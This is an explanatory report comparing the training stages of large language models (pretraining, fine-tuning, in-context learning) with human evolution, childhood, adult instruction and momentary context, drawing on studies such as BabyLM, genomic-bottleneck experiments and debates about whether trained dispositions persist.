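# Which human processes correspond to pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning

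## What do the three training stages do, and which human processes are they compared with?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on smaller and more selective data, usually to make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The assistant's behaviour also changes with the text users give it, which researchers call in-context learning. This is not strictly training, since nothing stored in the network changes, but most accounts list it with the other two.

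People often explain these stages by comparing them to human evolution, growing up, adult education, and reacting to an immediate situation. These comparisons conflict, which matters because people also use them to predict how models will behave, such as whether a model trained to be honest will stay honest after further training.

### Pretraining

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network processes these tokens using its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. At the start of pretraining, the weights are random, so the predictions are too.

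Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are, called a loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the standard one for a text of T tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000, an untrained network gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so its loss is about 11.5. A network that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. After each batch of text, a procedure called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. Pretraining consists of repeating this procedure an enormous number of times.

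*Olmo 3*, a report by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) on a model whose training stages are all public, describes training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 33 trillion for its larger model. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need almost 190,000 years to read the larger amount.

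Pretraining produces a base model, which developers have not yet fine-tuned. It continues the text it is given. Its training data includes a lot of French, so after "Le ciel est" it gives "bleu" a high probability. But if the input is an English question followed by "Reply in French", an answer in French is only one of many plausible continuations. The text might also continue with another question or a translation of the first.

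The difference shows up in tests reported by Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. They tested the base version of Command R, a model from the company Cohere, and counted a response as a pass only if every line was in the right language. The base model passed 85.3% of the time when the question was in French, but 1.6% of the time when the question was in English with an instruction to answer in French. So the model could already write French after pretraining, but it lacked the habit of following the instruction.

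### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights of a pretrained model. When the developer does it before release to turn the base model into an assistant, it is called post-training. When someone does it after that, such as a company adapting the assistant to its own customers, this report calls it later fine-tuning. Both use the same three main kinds of methods.

Demonstrations are the simplest. The developer collects inputs x with good answers y, and trains the model to make those answers more probable:

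$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the pretraining loss but counts only the answer's tokens. A demonstration for the French example would be an English question, the instruction to reply in French, and a good French answer. Much less direct demonstrations also work. Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the Command R base model on English-only demonstrations, and its pass rate on "reply in French" rose from 1.6% to 76.6%. A mixture with 10% of its data in other languages did slightly worse, at 69.4%. The researchers suggest that the model mainly had to learn to follow English instructions, which fits the base model's already high score on questions in French.

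Preference training uses two answers to the same input, one better (y⁺) and one worse (y⁻). For our example these could be a French answer and an English one. A common method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, widens the gap between their probabilities. Chen and colleagues write its loss for one such pair, in simplified form, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)]\big)$$

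where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The full version measures each probability relative to what the model gave before this stage began, so that the loss rewards a change in preference and discourages needless drift. When Marchisio and colleagues added preference training on top of the demonstrations, the French pass rate reached 82.1% with English data and 88.7% with multilingual data.

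In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the answer. The model produces its own attempts, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a widely used version in which the model writes 16 answers to each question. Each answer i receives a reward r_i, and from that an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

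An answer that scores above its group's average gets a positive advantage and becomes more probable, while one that scores below it becomes less probable. A penalty term limits how far the model moves from a reference copy of itself. An earlier DeepSeek model mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Suppose the target is French, half of a group's answers are wholly French, half are wholly English, and nothing else differs. The French answers would get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1, and the English answers a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. *R3S* (2026) uses a stricter reward that gives credit only when both the reasoning and the answer are in the target language.

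The habit is still imperfect, and in the DeepSeek work the language reward slightly lowered task performance. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested two small reasoning models that could reason in any language but had to answer in a specified one. On the hardest questions, one model fell below 90% consistency in six of eight languages and the other in seven. French was among the weaker languages.

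The three methods differ in where the training signal comes from. They do not differ in what they alter. All of them adjust the same weights by gradient descent, and each usually starts where the last one stopped. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) sets out the chain for a small version of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3: 861,812 demonstrations, then 371,767 preference pairs, then two rounds of reinforcement learning on about 37,000 prompts, each stage beginning from the weights that the previous one had produced. (Some developers save money by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, but those too are stored numbers that gradient descent changes.)

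Pretraining also works by gradient descent on these weights. It differs from fine-tuning in its random starting point, its data and, most plainly, the amount of training. For the 32-billion-weight model trained by Ettinger and colleagues, pretraining and the related stages that follow it took about 47 days. Post-training took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. The boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is not sharp. For example, near the end of the base model's training, Ettinger and colleagues mixed in instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for post-training.

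A small amount of fine-tuning can have a large effect because the model has already learned so much in pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information, including code, data and extra weights, one must add to a model to make it good at a task. For some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one photograph. They also compared copies of a model saved at different points in training. Pretrained copies could perform strongly, but typically needed megabytes to gigabytes of added information. Post-training reduced that amount by several orders of magnitude. This supports the rough view that pretraining provides most of an ability and post-training makes it easy to access. However, the study covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and its findings may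 not apply to traits such as honesty.

### In-context learning

When a model processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, to make its prediction. These depend on the weights and on the text so far. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the text alone. The text changes the activations, but the weights stay the same.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made in-context learning prominent with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. They put an instruction in the input, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text without gradient updates. They described pretraining as a slow outer loop that shapes the learner, and in-context learning as a faster inner loop within it. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one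 from pretraining.

Marchisio and colleagues also tested the same base model, which had a 1.6% pass rate in French, with the input laid out as a question followed by a space for the answer. The pass rate rose to 27.5%. Adding one worked example raised it to 93.2%, and five raised it to 95.9%. The examples were in languages other than the one being tested, so the model was not copying French from them. On this measure, a single example in the input was more effective than training on thousands of demonstrations.

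The effect ends with the context, though. Without the example, the base model behaves as it did before, because its weights haven't changed, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its new habit in every later conversation. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank the weights as the most stable place to keep what a system has learned and the context as the most volatile. They also describe systems that fall between these two cases. Some update part of the weights during use. Others save notes outside the model, and the effect outlasts the conversation only because the notes are put back into the context later. Contexts can also be long, having grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to a million in DeepSeek-V4.

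### The four human processes

The human side of the comparison has four candidates. The timescales below are rough.

| Process | Timescale | What it changes | Its part in a person's answering in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Thousands of generations | The genome | Gives infants the capacity to learn a language, but no French |
| Childhood development | Birth to about age 20 | The brain and character | A child in Lyon grows up speaking French |
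| Adult instruction | Hours to a few years | Skills and beliefs | An English speaker takes evening classes |
| Momentary context | Seconds to hours | Attention and short-term memory | A bilingual waiter hears "bonjour" and switches |

Evolution differs from the other three processes because it acts on populations. Selection changes which genomes are common, while each person's genome stays nearly fixed for life. Childhood, adult instruction and momentary context all affect an individual brain. Childhood and adult instruction both change the connections between neurons, with no sharp boundary between the two periods. Momentary context mainly changes which neurons are active, although people often remember a conversation afterwards, whereas a model with fixed weights does not retain one.

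A mapping assigns each training stage to a human process. There are three stages and four processes, so a mapping must leave a process out, let one stage stand for two, or split fine-tuning into post-training and later fine-tuning. People have tried nearly all of these options. They have compared pretraining to evolution and to childhood, and fine-tuning to a child's upbringing and to an adult's training course. In-context learning has drawn the widest range of comparisons, from a whole lifetime of learning to short-term memory. Brown and colleagues liken giving a model an instruction and one example to briefing workers on a crowdsourcing site, which is adult instruction on a very small scale. Some researchers doubt such comparisons, including Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the training of language models is quite unlike either evolution or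 human learning, even though they find the resulting assistants strikingly human-like.

### The argument from human stability

The choice of mapping matters most for the argument that models will keep their dispositions when taught because humans do. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as honesty or a readiness to help. The premise about humans sounds like common sense, since an honest accountant who takes a course in sales technique usually learns some technique and stays honest. Chen and colleagues start from a related claim, that the human brain picks up new knowledge without catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new material without the old. But their claim concerns knowledge and skills, not dispositions, and they use it to point out something that language models lack. The same sort of fact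 about people can therefore be used to predict how models will behave or to show how they differ from people.

Suppose the premise is true, and one process gives a person a disposition before a later process teaches them something else. These processes are easy to identify for the accountant, but each could correspond to several things in a model. The model's honesty might come from pretraining, which included writing by a great many honest people, or from post-training, in which the developer rewarded honest answers. The teaching might be post-training, later fine-tuning by a customer, or a few paragraphs in the context.

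Each choice produces a different claim, which needs a different experiment. If "disposition" means a tendency of the base model and "taught" means post-training, the test is to compare the model before and after the developer's work. If the disposition comes from post-training and the teaching is later fine-tuning, the test starts with the finished assistant and changes its weights again. If the teaching is a prompt, the test changes no weights. A disposition could persist after the change in one of these tests but not in another, without contradiction. Until someone assigns "disposition" and "taught" each to a stage, we can't choose among these experiments or apply the sentence about humans to a model.

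## Is pretraining like evolution?

Evolution and pretraining are both slow, resource-intensive processes that produce something able to learn quickly. In this comparison, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, the weights are like the genome, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to what the model learns after pretraining. If the comparison holds, a disposition from pretraining is like an inborn human tendency, such as a baby's interest in faces, rather than something learned from upbringing.

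### Versions of the comparison

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) described animals as the product of two nested loops. Evolution is the outer loop and runs over generations, while learning is the inner loop and runs over one animal's life. Brown and colleagues described the same structure a year later, but their inner loop, in-context learning, runs within a single stretch of text. Suppose a training document lists English words with their French translations. A network that can infer the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better, so gradient descent favours weights that do this. Over many documents, this produces a network that can learn a task from examples, although nobody programmed it to.

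The inner and outer loops can work differently. *From Frege to chatGPT*, a 2024 review of research on language and neural networks, points out that the inner loop can have a different learning rate or different biases from the gradient descent that produced it. Similarly, human brains evolved by natural selection but learn in other ways.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman takes the comparison furthest. He counts all gradient descent, including fine-tuning, as evolution, and only in-context learning as human learning. On this view, the honest accountant who takes a sales course corresponds to a model that reads some text, so her staying honest would not be evidence about a model whose weights someone has changed.

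Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, compares only pretraining to evolution. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to reach a starting point for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning could then correspond to something that happens within a lifetime. Karpathy compares the context to working memory, but he is wary of the whole analogy because animals evolved, while models imitate documents that people put on the internet. He therefore thinks of models as ghosts more than as animals.

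*A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a model's weights to DNA, the training loop to evolution and, more tentatively, the network's architecture to the processes that turn DNA into an adult. It compares the model's internal record of the current conversation to human knowledge. On this view, ChatGPT knows about Abraham Lincoln only as a child knows to pull its hand away from a hot oven. The things it knows in the way people know about Lincoln are those the user has told it. The author later withdrew most of the post, for reasons that affect how much the comparison can explain.

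### What the comparison explains

Buckman starts from four contrasts between people and neural networks. Networks have separate phases of training and use, while people learn all the time. Networks need far more text than any person encounters. They need a large dataset or a lot of trial and error to learn a new skill, while a person may need only an explanation. And networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting. These contrasts all compare gradient descent with learning within a lifetime, and they largely disappear if we compare it with evolution instead. Evolution is also slow, needs a lot of data, and can lose old abilities. One reader of Buckman's post gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater.

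The analogy with evolution fits the split between training and use especially well. A person's genome is fixed at conception and the brain learns afterwards, much as a model's weights are fixed before release and only the context varies from then on.

The analogy between pretraining and evolution is weaker when it comes to data. In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer estimates that an unbroken line of parents and children has received 730 billion words, assuming 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years. GPT-3 trained on a similar scale, about 300 billion tokens, but the training text of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model comes to roughly 25 trillion words, 34 times Grimmer's figure. The total is also a poor guide to what the lineage retained, because the sentences our ancestors heard were not stored in the genes they passed on, and selection acted only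 on who survived and had children.

The LessWrong post assumed that children hear too little language to learn it from experience, so evolution must supply most of what they need. After readers objected, its author could find no compelling reason for this assumption. Children also get a huge amount of information from seeing and handling the things that words describe. The author added that human learning involves several kinds of memory and reinforcement, and that people acquire new ways of learning as they grow up, so a single inner loop is too simple.

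Brown and colleagues treat the amount of text that pretraining needs as a weakness, which better algorithms or experience of the physical world might reduce. This is compatible with the comparison to evolution. The amount of text used in pretraining is a poor guide to how well the resulting model learns from its context, but the comparison doesn't show that pretraining has to use so much.

### How much information a genome can carry

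The comparison between weights and DNA runs into trouble over size. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits:

$$3.1\times10^{9}\times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2\times10^{9}\text{ bits} \approx 0.78\text{ GB}$$

People also cite a figure of three gigabytes, as Patel did in his conversation with Karpathy. That is about the size of the sequence in a plain text file, which uses one byte for each letter, four times as much as necessary.

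Zador compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to list the connections in a brain. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. The full list would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting the bits needed to record the strength of each connection.

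| | Size | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.78 GB | 1 |
| GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 2 bytes each | 350 GB | about 450 |
| List of the brain's connections, on Zador's assumptions | about 460,000 GB | about 600,000 |

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It does not apply to the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The worm's genome has room to specify them all, and the wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next. A human genome can only hold rules for growing a brain, but a very short rule can specify a great many connections. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size.

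Pretraining has no bottleneck like the genome. Gradient descent adjusts the same weights that the model uses to answer a question, so whatever pretraining puts into them is available at once. Zador made this point about networks trained on one task and reused for another. Training on the second task starts with all or most of the first network's connections, while an animal inherits only what its genome can encode.

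Buckman concedes that language models already have more weights than the genome has room for, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. A commenter on the LessWrong post went further, estimating that people acquire about 99.9% of what they know during their lives, if "know" refers to the strengths of their synapses, since a brain has trillions of synapses and the genome only billions of base pairs. The post's author accepted most of this criticism but replied that many synapses may be redundant, and that a small amount of compressed information can do a lot. The reply has some force, because counting synapses or weights gives only an upper limit on what a network stores, and a short rule can strongly constrain what a brain learns.

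*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a network's ability survives compression into a much smaller network. The researchers trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce its weights, then used the small network's output as the large network's new starting weights.

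The large network recognised 94% of digits before any further training when its weights came from a "genome" 322 times smaller than the network, compared with 10% for random weights and 98% after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, it still recognised 79%. A learner can therefore be born with a specific skill despite a bottleneck. However, the human genome would need to compress the brain's wiring about 600,000-fold, and recognising ten digits is a very simple skill.

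Zador had also suggested that a bottleneck might help by filtering out detail and keeping what generalises. The evidence is mixed. The compressed digit network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a network that started from random weights. In a larger network trained on colour photographs, Shuvaev and colleagues compressed the layers separately and moved some of them to a new task, reading house numbers. Compressed versions of the first two layers helped more than direct copies did, but compressed versions of the last two made learning worse than starting from random weights.

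### One continuous learner or many short lives

Gradient descent and natural selection are more alike mathematically than they look. Grimmer models a lineage of organisms that reproduce without sex and whose genes vary continuously. If φ is the lineage's average genotype in generation g, and F is fitness, then

$$\phi_{g+1}=\phi_g+\sigma_g^2\,\nabla\log F(\phi_g)+\xi_g$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which log-fitness rises fastest, so each generation takes a step uphill. The amount of genetic variation, σ², sets the step size, and ξ is random noise. Gradient descent on a language model takes small steps of the same kind. Grimmer's result requires the variation to be small, but it supports Buckman's remark that evolution behaves like gradient descent under certain assumptions.

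This resemblance concerns only a single step, though, and Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the analogy because of what happens between steps. He is arguing against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as humans did, and that the methods that kept them safe will then fail. In most species, he argues, each generation learns over a lifetime, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Selection then slightly changes which genes are common. Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates to one brain for every step that evolution takes.

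In ordinary training, each gradient step changes the network itself and the next step continues from there, so training doesn't repeatedly start a learner from scratch, improve it a billion times and then discard it. Pope thinks human abilities took off when culture let people pass on some of what they had learned instead of losing it all at death. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI training never had to overcome this loss between generations, so he sees no reason to expect a similar leap in AI.

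Pope's argument also affects whether human evolution is evidence that trained dispositions break down in a new environment. Some people think it is, because evolution selected humans for spreading their genes and modern humans care about other things. He replies that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs, since each brain learned its own values in its own surroundings. No brain learned its values in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. If he is right, this history is not evidence that a model's dispositions are fragile when its context changes.

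Pope overstates the contrast in two ways. Animals pass on more than genes, since the young of many species imitate their parents and inherit their gut microbes and surroundings. Pretraining also contains short-lived learners if we count in-context learning. The network starts each training text without a record of the previous ones, picks up what it can and loses it when the text ends. But these lives are extremely short, at most about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3, compared with Pope's billion brain updates. Pretraining also gives feedback on every token and for every weight, while selection responds only to how many offspring an animal leaves.

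A commenter on Pope's post suggested that reinforcement learning is closer to evolution in this respect, because a model may write a very long chain of reasoning before being scored. Another commenter replied that training can still use the content of that reasoning to adjust the weights, and that the model does not start afresh afterwards.

### Knowledge or a way of learning

Patel put a different objection to Karpathy. He said that evolution gives us the algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. A newborn in Lyon, for example, can learn French but knows none, whereas the Command R base model could already answer French questions in French.

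Karpathy accepted that the objection had a point. He replied that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and develops internal circuits for general abilities such as in-context learning, and that only the circuits resemble what evolution provides. He thinks the facts may even hold models back, because models rely on them too heavily, and he would like to remove some of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

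The distinction is less sharp in humans than Patel's objection suggests, because evolution also supplies some content. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Young raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. In other cases, evolution supplies a framework that experience fills in. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador suggests that human language may work similarly, with inborn circuits that help a child learn the words and grammar of a particular language.

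Grimmer's model shows why selection might produce either kind of inheritance. Suppose that each mistake an animal makes in childhood carries a probability ε of death. Its chance of surviving N mistakes is (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 1%, an animal that makes 100 mistakes has a 37% chance of growing up, and one that makes 20 has an 82% chance. Selection favours fewer mistakes over the whole of childhood, whether the animal knew what to do at birth or learned it quickly. The pretraining loss has a similar property. Because it is an average over the whole text, a network can reduce it by knowing more before the text begins or by learning more from the text as it goes along. This would explain why Karpathy sees both results in the same model. (Grimmer himself counts changes to the weights as learning within a lifetime, so he thinks ordinary training has no evolutionary loop at all.)

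An experiment on small networks produced ones that learned fast but started with almost no knowledge. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, gave each network in a population a short period of gradient descent and then scored it. The best performers produced the next generation. Each offspring inherited its parent's initial weights, plus random noise, but nothing its parent had learned, which is the feature of evolution that Pope emphasises.

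One task was to learn which attributes belong to which things, for example that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at this before training than the first generation had been. But when trained by gradient descent, they needed 148 passes through the data to exceed 99% accuracy, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history. On another task, balancing a pole, evolved networks kept it upright for about 5 time steps, much like untrained ones, while fully trained networks reached the maximum of 1,000. Even so, the evolved networks chose the same direction as the trained networks more often than expected by chance.

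Shuvaev and colleagues had found almost the opposite with their colour photographs. Their compressed networks started at 76% accuracy, against 10% for random weights, but improved no faster than an ordinary network would from the same score. A learner can therefore start with either a skill or a special talent for learning without having the other. Patel's distinction is real, and pretraining is unusual in providing so much of both.

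Midler and Pan Vazquez's result should be treated with caution, however. eLife published their paper with two critical reviews, and they had not revised it in response. One reviewer noted that the offspring inherit a complete set of weights, which no genome could carry. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that undergo repeated short bouts of gradient descent and noise without any selection. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much selection contributed. The other reviewer thought the method rediscovered one from 2020 and suspected that the results depend heavily on the settings. The networks failed the attribute task with 100 passes of training per generation, yet fewer than 200 were enough to master it in the later test.

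A suitable range of weight sizes may also explain the faster learning, without any inherited structure. When Shuvaev and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their digit network, its starting score fell to chance, but it still learned much faster than usual.

### Evolution as the engineer

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares training to learning within a lifetime rather than to evolution. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train and run a network, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained network's behaviour. Evolution corresponds to the engineers. Byrnes thinks that if any automated process resembles evolution, it is a search over network architectures, reward functions and settings such as the number of layers.

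Image recognition shows the difference between such a search and pretraining. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, while a fully connected network has no such restriction, so the two learn different things from the same photographs. Choosing the convolutional design builds in a strong bias before the network learns from any photographs.

This version avoids the size problem, since training code is short and specifies rules, like a genome. It also fits Pope's description better, because engineers comparing designs train a network with each one, discard the networks and keep the best design. Even so, Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run, whereas evolution required countless whole lifetimes.

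Byrnes's comparison fits in-context learning less well. He argues that people will design learning algorithms by hand, because these take a lot of compute to run and rest on simple principles, and will use gradient descent to find complicated things such as image classifiers. But nobody wrote the procedure a base model uses to learn a task from one example, and a network with random weights can't do it. Byrnes grants that GPT-3 learns in a limited sense, but doubts that this is the right kind of learning for general intelligence. Even limited learning matters to the narrower question of what pretraining resembles, because gradient descent produced it in roughly the way evolution produced human learning.

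Zador argues that training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, so "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, places pretraining somewhere between the two.

The choice between these accounts matters for explaining a model's dispositions. Suppose people are born with some tendency to care about others. If pretraining is evolution, the counterpart in a model is whatever tendencies the base model has. If evolution corresponds to engineering, the counterpart must lie in the architecture or the training objective, and next-token prediction includes nothing about caring for anyone. A base model's tendencies would then come from its training text, much as a child's habits come partly from the people around it.

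## Is pretraining like childhood, or something between childhood and evolution?

If a base model's tendencies come from its training text, pretraining is naturally compared to childhood. The random weights then correspond to a newborn's brain, the base model to a school-leaver, and post-training to learning a job. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel put this idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describing the first 13 to 18 years of life as a time when people produce little of economic value but come to understand the world.

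### The case for childhood

Comparing pretraining to childhood avoids the problem of the genomic bottleneck. People learn most of what they know after birth and store it in the same brain they later use, just as a model answers questions with the weights that pretraining adjusted.

Both processes seem to involve prediction. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point to evidence that a language model's probabilities help predict how long people take to read a word, where their eyes move and how their brains respond. This suggests that the brain predicts upcoming words too, although the evidence comes from people old enough to read rather than from infants.

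Childhood and pretraining both produce general competence before any specialised training. An 18-year-old can go on to become a nurse or an electrician, and developers can turn one base model into a coding assistant or a translator.

The most direct support comes from models that learned from what children heard. For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026), researchers recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In *The First 1000 Days*, a study based on these recordings, a model that started with no knowledge of language learned the sounds of English and thousands of words at close to the child's pace.

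*Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a study that built a separate model for each of eight children from audio recordings of the child's language environment. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict what came next. The model processed the recordings in order, one day at a time, and repeated each day's material at "night" to imitate sleep. Models trained on only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words. Models without the nightly repetition had difficulty learning words even when they received a lot of audio each day.

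So a model trained by prediction can learn a lot from a child's real experience, at least about vocabulary. But developers pretrain large language models on a mix of text from millions of writers, and no stage of the process corresponds to a day or a night.

### How much language each one receives

Bazin and colleagues estimate that children hear about 50 million words by age five. The other figures below use this report's earlier estimates, converted at three-quarters of a word per token.

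| Learner | Words | Multiple of the five-year-old's |
|---|---|---|
| Child by age five | 50 million | 1 |
| Person by age 20, at 20,000 words a day | 146 million | 3 |
| GPT-3 | about 225 billion | 4,500 |
| Line of ancestors over 100,000 years | 730 billion | about 15,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | about 25 trillion | 500,000 |

In 2020, pretraining fell between childhood and evolution on this measure, though much closer to evolution. It has since passed both. Counting what children see and touch is unlikely to raise their 50 million words to the equivalent of 25 trillion.

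The gap doesn't show how much of the text a model needs. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests this by limiting training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. At the five-year-old's rate, a child would take about ten years to hear 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the third round also limited models to about ten passes through the data, because no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times.

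A model can learn most common grammar without training on trillions of words. The contest's best-known test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The children sleep" and "The children sleeps". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries came close to a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which had trained on vastly more text.

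However, these scores overstate how well ordinary pretraining does, because GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. The best model in the review that only predicted the next word scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

Small models also do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists care about most. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first one instead gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words scored barely above chance on tests of question formation, while studies suggest that children process syntax much like adults by age five.

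Progress has been slow. In the third round's 100-million-word track, the best new entry averaged 58.4 on language tasks, while a version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, averaged 63.0. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a fourth round with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best grammar scores in that track as of May 2026: 80.75% in English, 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese. The paper's French-only model scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French, but the tests differ, so this doesn't mean that French is easier to learn.

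### Does it help to make the data more childlike?

If pretraining worked like childhood, we would expect models to benefit from the kind of experience children have, but so far they mostly haven't. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on transcripts of conversations with children or on Wikipedia. In another study they reviewed, a corpus rich in speech gave better results than Wikipedia, so the evidence is mixed. Many BabyLM entrants have tried presenting simple sentences before complex ones, as parents roughly do, without consistent gains.

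Adding images hasn't helped either. The only entry in the third round's track for text with images scored below both of the organisers' models, although the organisers think the image data they supplied may have held entrants back. They also introduced a track in which a larger model could respond to what the small one wrote. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. This slightly improved on the organisers' interactive model, but Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is still less effective than pretraining on natural text.

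Bazin and colleagues infer that language models and infants learn in different ways. They allow that children may instead respond to something transcripts leave out, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker. In either case, a child's experience is not especially useful to the models in these tests.

The contest also revealed a difference between models and children that is relevant to the comparison with evolution. The organisers hoped to test models by putting tasks in the input, but found that models trained on so little text did not develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the internal circuits that support this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is roughly 40 to 75 times what a five-year-old has heard, yet a five-year-old can learn a card game from a short explanation.

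If the child's ability to learn this way is largely inborn, pretraining has to build something that evolution gives to people. This fits Karpathy's view that the circuits formed in pretraining, rather than the facts, resemble an evolutionary inheritance. It also suggests why the amount of text a child gets might be too small for a network that starts with random weights, even if the rest of pretraining works like childhood.

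### Does early learning become fixed?

Childhood matters to the argument from human stability because people expect early learning to last. For example, people who begin a second language after early childhood usually find it harder to master. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language, but children can lose theirs. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of Korean-born adoptees in France who no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

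Researchers disagree about why this changes with age. The brain may become less plastic, meaning less easily altered, on a biological schedule. Or learning itself may make a network rigid, because connections that have settled into useful values become hard to change. A standard language model has no biological schedule, so researchers can use one to test whether learning alone is enough to cause the rigidity.

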